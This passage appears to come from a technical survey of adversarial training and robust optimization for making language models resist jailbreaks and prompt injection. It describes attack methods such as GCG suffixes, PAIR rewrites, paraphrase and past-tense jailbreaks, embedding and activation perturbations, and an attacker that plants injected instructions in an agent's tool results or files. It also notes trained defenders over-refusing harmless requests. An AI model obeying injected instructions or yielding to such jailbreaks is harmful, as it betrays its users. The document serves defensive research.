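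The objective depends on the attacker's reward. If the reward is log L(x) and β = 1, Q* is proportional to P(x) · L(x), the same distribution that the crude attacker described earlier produces. Training the defender to lower L(x) on fresh samples from this distribution lowers the average of L(x)² under P, which gives the tail far less extra weight than a small β does.

When the defender trains on stored refusals, its step follows the gradient of the refusal loss instead of the gradient of L(x). The step will often lower β log Z too, but the identity no longer guarantees this.

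The attacker's instructions also affect the risk measure. Hong and colleagues draw each instruction from a dataset and apply the KL penalty separately for each one. The defender's implied objective is then the average of β log Z over instructions. A small β moves the attacker toward the most harmful prompts for each instruction, but it can't make the most dangerous instructions come up more often. If each instruction named one family, the attacker would still write E prompts 0.1% of the time at any β.

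### The worst of N samples

Developers can also select attacks without training the attacker. They sample N prompts from P, estimate L(x) for each, and train the defender on the worst one. Best-of-n sampling is the same procedure applied to responses, with a reward in place of harm. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of its outputs.

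Rank all the prompts in P from safest to most harmful, and let u be a prompt's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst of N samples lies at or below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The density at u is therefore N·u^(N−1), and the expected harm of the selected prompt is

∫ from 0 to 1 of N·u^(N−1) · L_u du,

where L_u is the harm at position u. This is a weighted average of the quantiles of L(x), with most of the weight near the top. *Analyzing distortion riskmetrics and weighted entropy for unimodal and symmetric distributions* (2025) includes it as a special case of a measure called nth-order expected shortfall.

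With N = 20, the selected prompt comes from E with probability 1 − 0.999^20, or 2.0%. It comes from D 62.2% of the time, from C 32.0% and from B 3.9%. The expected L(x) is 0.40.

This is lower than the 0.51 for CVaR at 5%, and the same ordering holds in general. The density N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so selecting the worst of N can't make a prompt more than N times as likely as in P. In its dual form, CVaR with α = 1/N is the highest average harm possible under that limit, so the expected worst of N can't exceed it. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a wider class, spectral risk measures, and notes that each is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The expected worst of N belongs to this class, and its mixture gives weight N(N−1)·α·(1−α)^(N−2) to the tail fraction α. The weighted average of α is 2/(N+1), or 9.5% when N = 20.

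By Danskin's theorem, the defender's gradient for a batch's maximum is the gradient at its worst prompt, unless there is a tie. Training on the worst prompt from each fresh batch of N therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the expected maximum. But finding rare prompts takes large batches. E makes up half the selected prompts only when N is about 693, and reaching the 99.4% share it has under the attacker with β = 0.05 takes an N of about 5,100.

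Selecting the worst of N uses only the ranking of prompts, whereas exponential weighting also uses the size of L(x). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two densities. They coincide if the reward in the exponential is the logarithm of the rank u and β = 1/(N−1). If a better defender lowers every L(x) by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, so selecting the worst of N keeps its emphasis on the tail, while an attacker with a fixed β moves back toward P.

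Attack success rates alone don't distinguish these attackers. The attacker with β = 0.15 and the worst-of-20 attacker both write prompts with an average L(x) of 0.40, but they would train the defender on very different failures. With β = 0.15, 17% of the prompts come from E and 30% from A and B, compared with 2% and 4% for the worst of 20. The attacker with β = 0.15 also stays closer to P, with a KL divergence of 1.47 compared with 1.94. Researchers often calculate the divergence for the best of n as log n − (n−1)/n, which would give 2.05 here, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound.

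### Harm recorded as yes or no

These calculations all use L(x), but a judge often records only whether one response was harmful. If developers calculate tail risk directly from those verdicts, the result depends only on the defender's mean harm.

Let m be the mean of L(x) when prompts come from P. Because each verdict is 0 or 1, m is also the share of single responses that the judge marks harmful. The three measures become the following.

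| Selection rule | Risk over single verdicts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fraction α | min(1, m/α) | 1 at α = 5% |
| KL penalty β | β log(1 + m(e^(1/β) − 1)) | 0.47 at β = 0.2 |
| Worst of N | 1 − (1 − m)^N | 0.73 at N = 20 |

None of these measures can rank two defenders in the opposite order from m. Zhai and colleagues prove the result in the first row for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. In the example, 6.4% of responses are harmful, so the worst 5% are all harmful and CVaR is at its maximum of 1. Below that maximum, CVaR is the mean divided by α.

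In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in a broad family of DRO methods, including those that limit the KL divergence from the training distribution. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong and the worst-case error rate is below 1, one classifier has a lower worst-case error rate than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate. An adversary that can only reweight examples can raise the error rate only by moving weight from correct predictions to errors, and the size of the increase depends only on how common errors already are.

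Training with a graded loss, such as the negative log-probability of the right answer, does not necessarily solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of models, a solution of the DRO problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss that puts more weight on badly misclassified examples. The classifier may then become more robust in terms of the graded loss but not in terms of the errors that people care about. Similarly, a defender could learn to give refusals a higher probability on its worst prompts while the judge's verdicts barely change.

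The tail reading still holds if the averaging over responses happens before the tail is taken. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which err on the same example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at the 10% level. Choosing one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because no example has an error probability above 0.2.

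A language model that samples its responses is random in the same way, so the defender with the lower mean L(x) can have the worse tail. In the five-family example, the defender trained against D alone has a lower mean than the one trained against E alone, but at α = 0.1% its CVaR over prompts is 0.95, compared with 0.50 for the other. CVaR over single verdicts is 1 for both.

Reinforcement learning correctly averages over responses before exponentiating. The expected reward for writing a prompt is L(x), even if each response earns only 0 or 1, so the optimal attacker still weights prompts by exp(L(x)/β). Selecting the worst of N is more sensitive to chance. If the developers judge one response to each of 20 prompts and choose at random among those that drew harm, or among all 20 if none did, the selected prompts have an average L(x) of 0.22 instead of 0.40. This is because a mild prompt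 that happened to draw a harmful response is as likely to be selected as a prompt from E that drew one. Judging more responses per prompt reduces this error but multiplies the number of responses to generate and judge.

Averaging first is harder to justify when an attacker can retry. The CVaR then overstates the protection gained by spreading risk thinly across prompts, as the five classifiers do. With k tries, the relevant harm is the chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − L(x))^k. As k grows, this approaches 1 for every prompt with any chance of success, and CVaR again depends only on the share of prompts in P that can ever succeed.

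## Reweighting hard prompts instead of generating new ones

A developer who already has a large collection of prompts can shift training toward the worst ones without an attacker by giving them more weight in the defender's loss. Most work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) takes this form. The inner maximum is easy to compute because the developer can measure the loss on every prompt in the collection.

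### Weighting groups of prompts

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, divides the data into groups and minimizes the average loss of the worst group. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_b · L_b(θ) ],

where L_b is the average loss in group b and q is any set of non-negative group weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, however small that group is. If the five families are the groups, all the weight goes to E, whereas CVaR at 5% could raise E to only 2%. The price is that somebody has to define the groups, and harm within a group still counts only as an average.

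Oren and colleagues (2019) found groups automatically for language modeling, where documents rarely come with labels. Michel and colleagues describe the uncertainty set of this method, topic CVaR, as mixtures of topics from a topic model, an algorithm that sorts documents by the words they share. The CVaR limit then applies to whole topics instead of single documents. Because the method averages within each topic, the measure doesn't reduce to the overall mean when verdicts are yes-or-no.

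Measured losses are noisy, so moving all the weight to the current worst group at every step would make training erratic. Panaganti and colleagues change the weights gradually. They train language models on math problems, which they group by how often the model has recently solved them, and repeat four steps:

1. Calculate the mean loss of the current batch's prompts in each group.
2. Update each group's score, a running average: S_b ← (1 − κ) · S_b + κ · (mean loss), where κ sets how quickly old results fade.
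3. Clip the score to a fixed range and set the group's weight to exp(η · S_b), where η controls how sharply the weights favor high losses.
4. Multiply the training signal from each prompt by its group's weight, up to a cap.

Suppose the scores equal L(x) in the five-family example and η = 10. After normalization, E gets 98.8% of the weight, D gets 1.1% and the other three together get less than 0.1%. The attacker with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the same exponential by each family's share in P, so it gave E only 59.5%. Panaganti and colleagues show that the objective behind these weights, (1/η) · log Σ exp(η · L_b), exceeds the worst group's loss by at most log(B)/η for B groups. That limit is 0.16 here, and the actual excess is about 0.001.

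### Gains in reasoning and preferences

Most of the recent evidence concerns reasoning or preferences, not safety. Panaganti and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on mathematical and scientific problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Compared with unweighted training, their method raised the share solved from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

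The weights favored problems of intermediate difficulty, which Panaganti and colleagues call the reasoning frontier, over the hardest ones. Their choice of loss may partly explain this. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward for that prompt from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. For freshly sampled responses, the advantages average zero on every prompt, regardless of difficulty. A loss built from them therefore doesn't directly measure how often the model fails, so minimizing it over the worst group is not the same as minimizing the worst failure rate.

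Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply distributionally robust optimization within responses, giving more weight to difficult passages. They report gains of 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but neither benchmark measures harmful behavior.

Other researchers have added DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two algorithms for cases where preferences change after training. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a KL-based uncertainty set and gives more weight to examples that match human preferences.

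Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compare group reweighting with a method that goes beyond the collected prompts by slightly altering each prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) in the direction that raises the loss. Their full method combines this with group reweighting and an allowance for wrong preference labels. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on simulated preferences and tested it after changing the group shares, the prompts' wording and the preferences together. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

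| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.4% |
| Group reweighting only | 76.1% |
| Altered embeddings only | 79.7% |
| Full method | 79.9% |

Even when only the group proportions changed, altering embeddings did better than reweighting groups (80.4% vs. 76.8%). In these tests, training on variations missing from the dataset helped more than reweighting the examples already in it. But an altered embedding may not correspond to any text a person could type.

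### Safety training and the missing signal

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, apply difficulty weighting directly to safety. They build a dataset balanced across seven categories of harm, train a reward model for each category and multiply each GRPO advantage by a difficulty coefficient. They report better safety than all their baselines with no loss of usefulness. It is unclear how much of this comes from the weighting. They write that a larger coefficient marks an easier example, but also that the method concentrates on the most challenging cases. The weights also vary little between prompts in the same category, by a factor of at most 1.5 if the measured difference between the model's response and the safe example lies between 0 and 1.

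A larger factor might not help on the most dangerous prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that GRPO learns nothing about safety from a prompt if all the sampled responses are unsafe. With yes-or-no rewards, every response then has the average reward and an advantage of zero, and multiplying zero by a large weight changes nothing. The chance that G responses include both safe and unsafe ones is

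1 − L(x)^G − (1 − L(x))^G.

For family E with eight responses, this figure is only 34%. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, half of the sets of eight contained only unsafe responses.

Drawing 32 responses raises the chance of a mixed set on an E prompt to 81%. Panaganti and colleagues tested a related idea on reasoning problems. They gave some difficulty groups more responses while keeping the average number fixed, and the gains were about as large as those from reweighting.

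Chen and colleagues instead add a safe reference response for each harmful prompt and train the model to reproduce it. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 32.6% after ordinary GRPO and 3.2% after their full method. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the HarmBench rate barely changed, from 31.9% to 30.9%, but the rate on a set of jailbreaks fell from 36.5% to 16.8%. The full method also filters responses and changes the rewards and the KL penalty, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reference responses.

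*SAVeR²* (2026), another safety training method, selects moderately difficult prompts for each model. It discards prompts the model already handles well because they produce almost no gradient. This is a sensible use of computing time, but it differs from minimizing the worst case, since the worst prompts may be too hard to provide a signal.

### Mislabeled prompts and outliers

A common objection to weighting by loss is that some high losses come from mistakes in the data. Suppose the judge wrongly marks safe responses as harmful on 2% of prompts, and the developers train on the 5% with the highest loss. Mislabeled prompts could then make up 40% of the training data. If those prompts are harmless requests, the defender may learn to refuse them.

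Weighting groups reduces the effect of isolated judging errors. Two wrongly judged prompts in a group of 100 raise its average harm score by at most 0.02. Weighting groups does not help if the judge makes the same mistake throughout a group, for example on all medical questions. Capping the weights, as Panaganti and colleagues do, limits the damage from any one misjudged group but also the emphasis on a real weakness.

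Another reply is to remove outliers. Cheng and colleagues leave out the reward gaps furthest from the category's mean when they calculate the average gap between safe examples and the model's own responses. But the loss alone may not distinguish a rare, severe failure from a labeling error, so developers need another check, such as a second judge or a person who reads the responses.

Jian and Yang change the loss to account for labeling errors. Ordinary DPO rewards a model without limit for preferring the chosen response more strongly. They assume that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be reversed, which makes the best margin finite, at log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 when ρ = 5%. When they deliberately reversed training labels at random, a method designed for random errors did best. Their own method did best at high error rates when they instead reversed the pairs with the clearest preferences.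 These tests measured preference accuracy, so they don't show that the correction would preserve rare safety failures while discarding mistakes.

Group DRO can overfit to a small group even when the labels are correct. If a collection contains only one prompt from family E, group DRO will put nearly all the weight on it. The defender could memorize a refusal to that prompt and remain unsafe on the rest of the family. For a simplified class of models, Jian and Yang prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving this error bound takes about 16 times as many examples in that group. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameter changes can reduce memorization, but neither adds information about the missing E prompts.

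### From weights to a generative adversary

Michel and colleagues replaced hand-designed weights with a neural adversary, a language model that assigns a probability to each text and its label. The uncertainty set contains the distributions that this model can represent within a KL limit of the data. In principle the adversary searches for the worst such distribution while a classifier learns to do well on it. In practice, training this game directly was unstable, so they made three changes:

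1. They replaced the KL limit with a penalty of fixed strength τ, because enforcing the limit exactly was intractable.
2. They reversed the direction of the KL divergence between the adversary and the ideal worst-case distribution. The adversary then learns by fitting real examples weighted by exp(loss/τ), which avoids the noisy gradients of the original objective. They call this a crude approximation, and its optimum may differ from the original one.
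3. They trained the classifier on real examples, weighted by how much more likely the adversary now makes them than it did at the start. Training on the adversary's own text would have exposed the classifier to unrealistic examples and wrong labels.

On a toy problem with two kinds of data, the version with a KL limit reached 58.4% accuracy on the worse kind, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. The relaxed version reached 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

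They then tested the method on movie reviews and on two collections of tweets labeled for toxic language. They added a meaningless opening to 95% of the negative movie reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so that a classifier could mistake it for a sign of negativity. The table gives accuracy on the group where it was lowest. Only the method in the last column uses group labels during training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Topic CVaR | KL reweighting | Neural adversary | Group DRO |
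|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2.2% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 67.7% |
| 25,000 tweets | 53.2% | 45.3% | 54.1% | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | 19.6% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 55.2% |

The neural adversary beat the other methods that lacked group labels, but group DRO did better on all three tasks. Average accuracy on movie reviews fell from 95.1% with ordinary training to 84.2% with the neural adversary.

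The results depended on when training stopped. In a separate test on movie reviews, the version with the best average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The version that did best against adversaries saved during training reached about 32%, and the version chosen using known groups reached 51%.

Because of the third change, the classifier never trained on generated text, so the method is still a form of reweighting. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes a successor that drops the generative model and learns the weights directly. Michel reports that it reliably outperformed other DRO methods and needed little tuning.

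### What generation adds and loses

Let P̂ be the distribution of prompts in a fixed collection. Reweighting produces distributions of the form Q(x) = w(x) · P̂(x), so a prompt absent from the collection has probability zero whatever the weights. The highest risk reweighting can reach is the largest L(x) in the collection. If the collection contains no prompts from E, the worst case appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.95.

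An attacker that writes new prompts can reach E even if the collection contains no example of it, but the developers can no longer find the inner maximum exactly. They can rank a finite collection by estimated L(x), but they can't check every possible text, so they have to rely on whatever prompts the attacker learns to find.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) shows both effects in inventory planning and robot navigation. Its adversary must belong to a chosen family of generators and produce samples close to those of the original model. In simulated inventory decisions under rare conditions, planning with the original model cost 22.6 more than planning with the true distribution. KL reweighting of the original samples raised this excess to 26.6, while the generative adversary reduced it to 9.0.

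A robot that planned with the original model's predictions of pedestrian movement had 22 collisions in 200 navigation tasks. KL reweighting cut this to 14 and the generative adversary to 11. A third adversary, which could alter the predicted paths without following the generator's learned patterns, made the robot's plans worse. The robot had 34 collisions and reached its goal in only 142 tasks, compared with 195 for the generative adversary. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that their search finds the true maximum, but they acknowledge that it generally finds only an approximate solution.

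Developers can combine generation with reweighting by having an attacker generate a set of prompts, then updating the prompts' weights as the defender learns. If most of the stored attacks came from E, group DRO would shift weight to D once L(x) on E fell below 0.50, without a new search. But a family would still have no weight if the attacker never generated prompts from it.

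## What the attacker is allowed to write

An attacker may also miss family E because its developers have forbidden such prompts. The developers choose the constraint set X, which contains every prompt the attacker may write, and the worst case depends on that choice. Adding prompts to X can raise the maximum harm but never lower it. A limit on harm over X therefore holds for every subset of X, but it may not hold for prompts outside X. Worst-case results from two papers are comparable only if their attackers had the same constraint set.

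### Length, fluency, goals and turns

Many academic attackers start from a fixed harmful request and may only add a suffix of limited length, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to check. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common search method, uses the defender's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and it often produces gibberish.

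A KL penalty rules out no text that the reference model could write, but in practice it excludes most gibberish. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 20-token suffix a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the whole suffix has a probability of 10^(-100). At β = 0.05, an optimal attacker can multiply a prompt's probability by at most 485 million, which is far too little to make up for that, however well the suffix works. GCG has no such penalty, so a person running it can still use such a suffix.

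There is still a case for concentrating on natural text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that a model may refuse an elaborate optimized attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. The paper distinguishes prompts that exploit one model's quirks from natural prompts that tend to draw harmful responses from many models. Among attacks developed on Llama3-8B, natural-looking prompts succeeded more often than GCG suffixes when tried on five other models.

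Most attackers also have a fixed goal, such as a particular harmful request, and may change only how they pursue it. This makes success easier to judge and stops the attacker from switching to whichever goal the defender guards least. Papers differ on how much of the original request the attacker must keep. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame reward the attacker for preserving the request's meaning, whereas Hu and colleagues count any prompt that leads to harmful content as a success.

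An attacker with several turns can adapt to the defender's replies, so x changes from a single text to a strategy that specifies a message for every possible reply. With 100 possible messages per turn and 100 possible replies, there are 100 one-turn strategies and 10^202 two-turn strategies. If harm in any reply counts, the two-turn worst case is at least as bad as the one-turn case. Wallace and colleagues use both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks in training, and let the multi-turn attacker steer a conversation before making its harmful request. They acknowledge that their attacker, GPT-Red, has had less training on multi-turn attacks.

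### The rules for GPT-Red

GPT-Red mainly attacks agents, which are models that use tools such as web search, email or a terminal. For indirect prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files. If the defender searches the web, GPT-Red may replace one result. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red may add or alter a few inessential files, such as downloaded market reports. It may not touch privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent. The training program usually picks the insertion point in advance and places the attack there.

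These limits describe an outsider who can publish a web page or send an email but does not control the user's computer. The defender is supposed to follow AGENTS.md because it carries the user's authority, so training against an attacker that could edit that file could teach the defender to ignore its user. But the limits leave out some realistic attacks. A stranger might control two pages that the defender reads one after the other, or persuade the user to download a project that already contains a hostile AGENTS.md.

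GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point, and it can test a limited number of attacks on the defender. Sometimes it also receives everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each token. This information makes the worst allowed prompt easier to find, but it doesn't change which prompts are allowed. Outsiders often lack such access, so testing with an attacker that has it gives a more cautious estimate of the risk.

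Programs and language models then check the attack, and an invalid attack earns zero reward. Some environments require the attack to match the tool's usual format, since a real search engine would not return a malformed result. Some limit its length, which makes sense for small spaces such as a banner or a calendar entry. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the user's task requires. Otherwise the defender could fail its task without obeying any malicious instruction.

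Jailbreak training uses two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change such as translation, because the response would give the user nothing materially new. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

Zero reward deters invalid attacks only if the checks catch most of them. Suppose the checks miss 10% of invalid attacks, and every one they miss succeeds. Invalid attacks then earn an average reward of 0.10, less than the 0.40 from valid attacks that succeed 40% of the time. Once training cuts that success rate to 5%, invalid attacks earn twice as much as valid ones. The checks therefore have to improve along with the defender. Wallace and colleagues judged their own checks highly effective after a qualitative assessment.

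Even an attacker who obeys every rule can exploit ambiguous grading. In one exercise, the system prompt told the defender not to use symbols or pictograms, and the attacker, posing as a user, asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program would count an ordinary Chinese answer as a violation, so a defender trained on this reward could learn to refuse to write Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases.

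In another exercise, the defender had to classify "the attacker's message". GPT-Red labeled one part of its text as the message and another as a database record. The defender reasonably classified only the part labeled as the message, but the rule was meant to cover the whole text, so the attack counted as a success. Restricting the attacker's text would not solve either problem. The developers need to clarify the instruction or correct the grader instead. Wallace and colleagues also check that the environment is legitimate before they give a reward.

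### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Searching over text is slow because an attacker can only swap one token for another. Inside the model, however, every token has an embedding whose numbers can change by any amount, so an attacker with access to the model can follow the gradient through them directly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this for continuous adversarial training:

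1. They take a harmful request, a safe response to it and a harmful one.
2. They calculate how to change the request's embeddings to make the harmful response more likely.
3. They take ten small steps in that direction, keeping the change to each token within a radius ε.
4. They train the defender to make the safe response more likely and the harmful response less likely on the altered request. They also train it on ordinary conversations so that it remains useful.

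Finding one attack this way takes 20 passes through the network. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, takes 2,570. Over a full training run, continuous training needed at least 299 times fewer passes.

Latent adversarial training alters the activations, the numbers that the model's later layers compute from the embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) look for the small change that most increases the loss on the desired output, then train the model to produce that output despite the change. They hoped that failures which are hard to trigger with text would be easier to trigger by changing activations, so developers could fix them without finding the prompts that cause them.

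Casper and colleagues describe this as a relaxation of the search over text. In optimization, a relaxation replaces a set that is hard to search with a larger, easier one that contains it, so the maximum over the larger set is an upper bound on the original maximum. The larger set here includes impossible cases because, as they note, real inputs generally cannot produce every internal state.

With a small radius, however, the larger set may not contain the text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. They alter only the tokens already in the request, so the set contains no prompts with an added suffix. If every other token's embedding is more than ε away, the original request is the only real text in the set. A model could then be safe on the whole set and still fail on rewordings or suffixes, so any protection against them has to come from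 generalization.

Training against embedding attacks does give some robustness to text attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same loss but without altering the embeddings, its robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, though their p-value implies that they compared only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) says it "remains unclear" why training against embedding attacks helps against text attacks, and analyzes a simplified model, a linear transformer that performs regression.

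Casper and colleagues got mixed results and did not test jailbreaks. Latent training did much better than ordinary adversarial training on images and slightly better on the injury-classification task of Ziegler and colleagues. In one experiment with Llama-2, it did worse at removing trojans, which are hidden triggers planted through corrupted training data. Casper and colleagues found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to choose the size of the change.

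Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the attacker alter activations at several layers, but only at the prompt's positions, to make a particular harmful response more likely. They combined this with embedding attacks and compared the result with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request after seeing the defender's responses, and from 3.9% to 0.9% for GCG. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

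Later work restricts the perturbations or reduces the computation they require. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes the internal features associated with refusal, because jailbreaks often succeed by removing or altering them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a latent method as a lightweight alternative to updating all of a model's parameters.

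### Comparisons with text attacks

*MixAT* (2025) compares several constraint sets on Zephyr-7B. Its own method first paraphrases a harmful request, then alters the embeddings of the paraphrase. The last column of the table gives the share of requests for which at least one attack in the evaluation succeeded.

| What the training attacker may change | Paraphrase attack | PAIR | GCG suffix | At least one attack |
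|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings (continuous training) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Activations (latent training with a KL penalty) | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Either paraphrases or embeddings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
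| Embeddings of paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT plus suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on suffixes stopped all suffix attacks but left the model open to paraphrases, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. Testing either model only on the kind of attack it was trained on would give a success rate of 2.5% or less, although at least one attack worked on 77.5% of requests. Adding suffixes to MixAT halved the share of requests on which some attack worked, but training took eight times as much compute.

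Small differences in this table mean little because the percentages come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 test requests. MixAT's 15.0% would then be six requests. The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers run the attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against Zephyr-7B 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% of the time after R2D2, but in the *MixAT* comparison PAIR succeeded more often after continuous training than after R2D2.

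Hu and colleagues also combine natural prompts with embedding attacks. They use a diffusion language model, which can work backward from a harmful response to prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behavior, they sample 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 most effective, and alter their embeddings. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

Their theoretical guarantee concerns an average. They measure the difference between the generator's prompts and real prompts by total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If this is at most ε on average and the loss never exceeds M, the average worst-perturbation loss under the two distributions differs by at most 2Mε. A generator that omitted family E but was otherwise accurate would have a total variation of only 0.001, so the bound would be 0.002M even though the generator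 never produced the most dangerous prompts.

### From short attacks to long ones

A defender can sometimes resist attacks outside its training set if they differ only in length. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that resisting suffixes of length M requires training only on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M. They prove an upper bound on the error of a linear transformer that performs regression. The part of this bound that depends on length is proportional to

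M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and testing. Doubling the test length multiplies this term by four, and doubling the training length divides it by 16. The result assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and it does not directly cover language models.

To test the idea on language models, Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens (M_test). GCG's success rate rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train in all five, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced success by at least 30% in every setting. It also took less time than training on 50-token suffixes, at 13.8 hours rather than 20.4 for Vicuna-7B.

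The pattern was weaker for suffix attacks that the models had not trained on. For two of these attacks, it appeared in only some models. For two others, training usually reduced the success rate to almost zero, which left little variation to explain. Longer training suffixes did not help much against PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. A model that resists short suffixes may therefore resist longer ones but remain vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

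### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

A narrow set of allowed attacks can exclude real ones without developers noticing. Xhonneux and colleagues observed that most harmful requests in common training sets are commands. Their own models and the R2D2 model often refused commands but complied with the same requests phrased as polite questions. R2D2 would even refuse a command to tell a story. Training on a narrow set can also make other attacks more effective. When Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier against small pixel changes, most versions became more vulnerable to other kinds of alteration.

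A set that is too wide can direct training toward inputs that will never occur. Suppose we add a sixth family to the example, consisting of internal states that no text can produce, with L(x) = 0.99. An exact minimax attacker would choose only this family until its harm fell to 0.95, so the defender would train until then against a danger no user could create. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping altered activations within the range observed in the current batch.

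Allowing a wide set of attacks can also make a defender less useful. In the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues, a larger ε gave more robustness but lower scores on MMLU, and the most robust models were useless. *MixAT* tested Llama3-8B on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model scored 84.4% after training on paraphrases alone and 40.0% after training on altered embeddings of paraphrases.

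### Checking a constraint set

To look for omissions, developers can collect attacks that have worked on real systems and count how many their rules would have rejected. If the rules would have rejected 30 of 200, the allowed set leaves out 15% of the known attacks. The true share may be higher, because nobody can collect attacks that went unnoticed. Developers can also exclude one kind of attack from training and use it only for testing. If they count a request as broken when any attack succeeds, as *MixAT* does, strong results on familiar attacks can't hide a failure on others.

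To find inputs that no real attacker could produce, researchers can check whether an outsider could make each permitted edit. For embedding attacks, they can search for real text with similar embeddings and test whether it still draws a harmful response. If it rarely does, attackers probably can't produce most of the permitted inputs.

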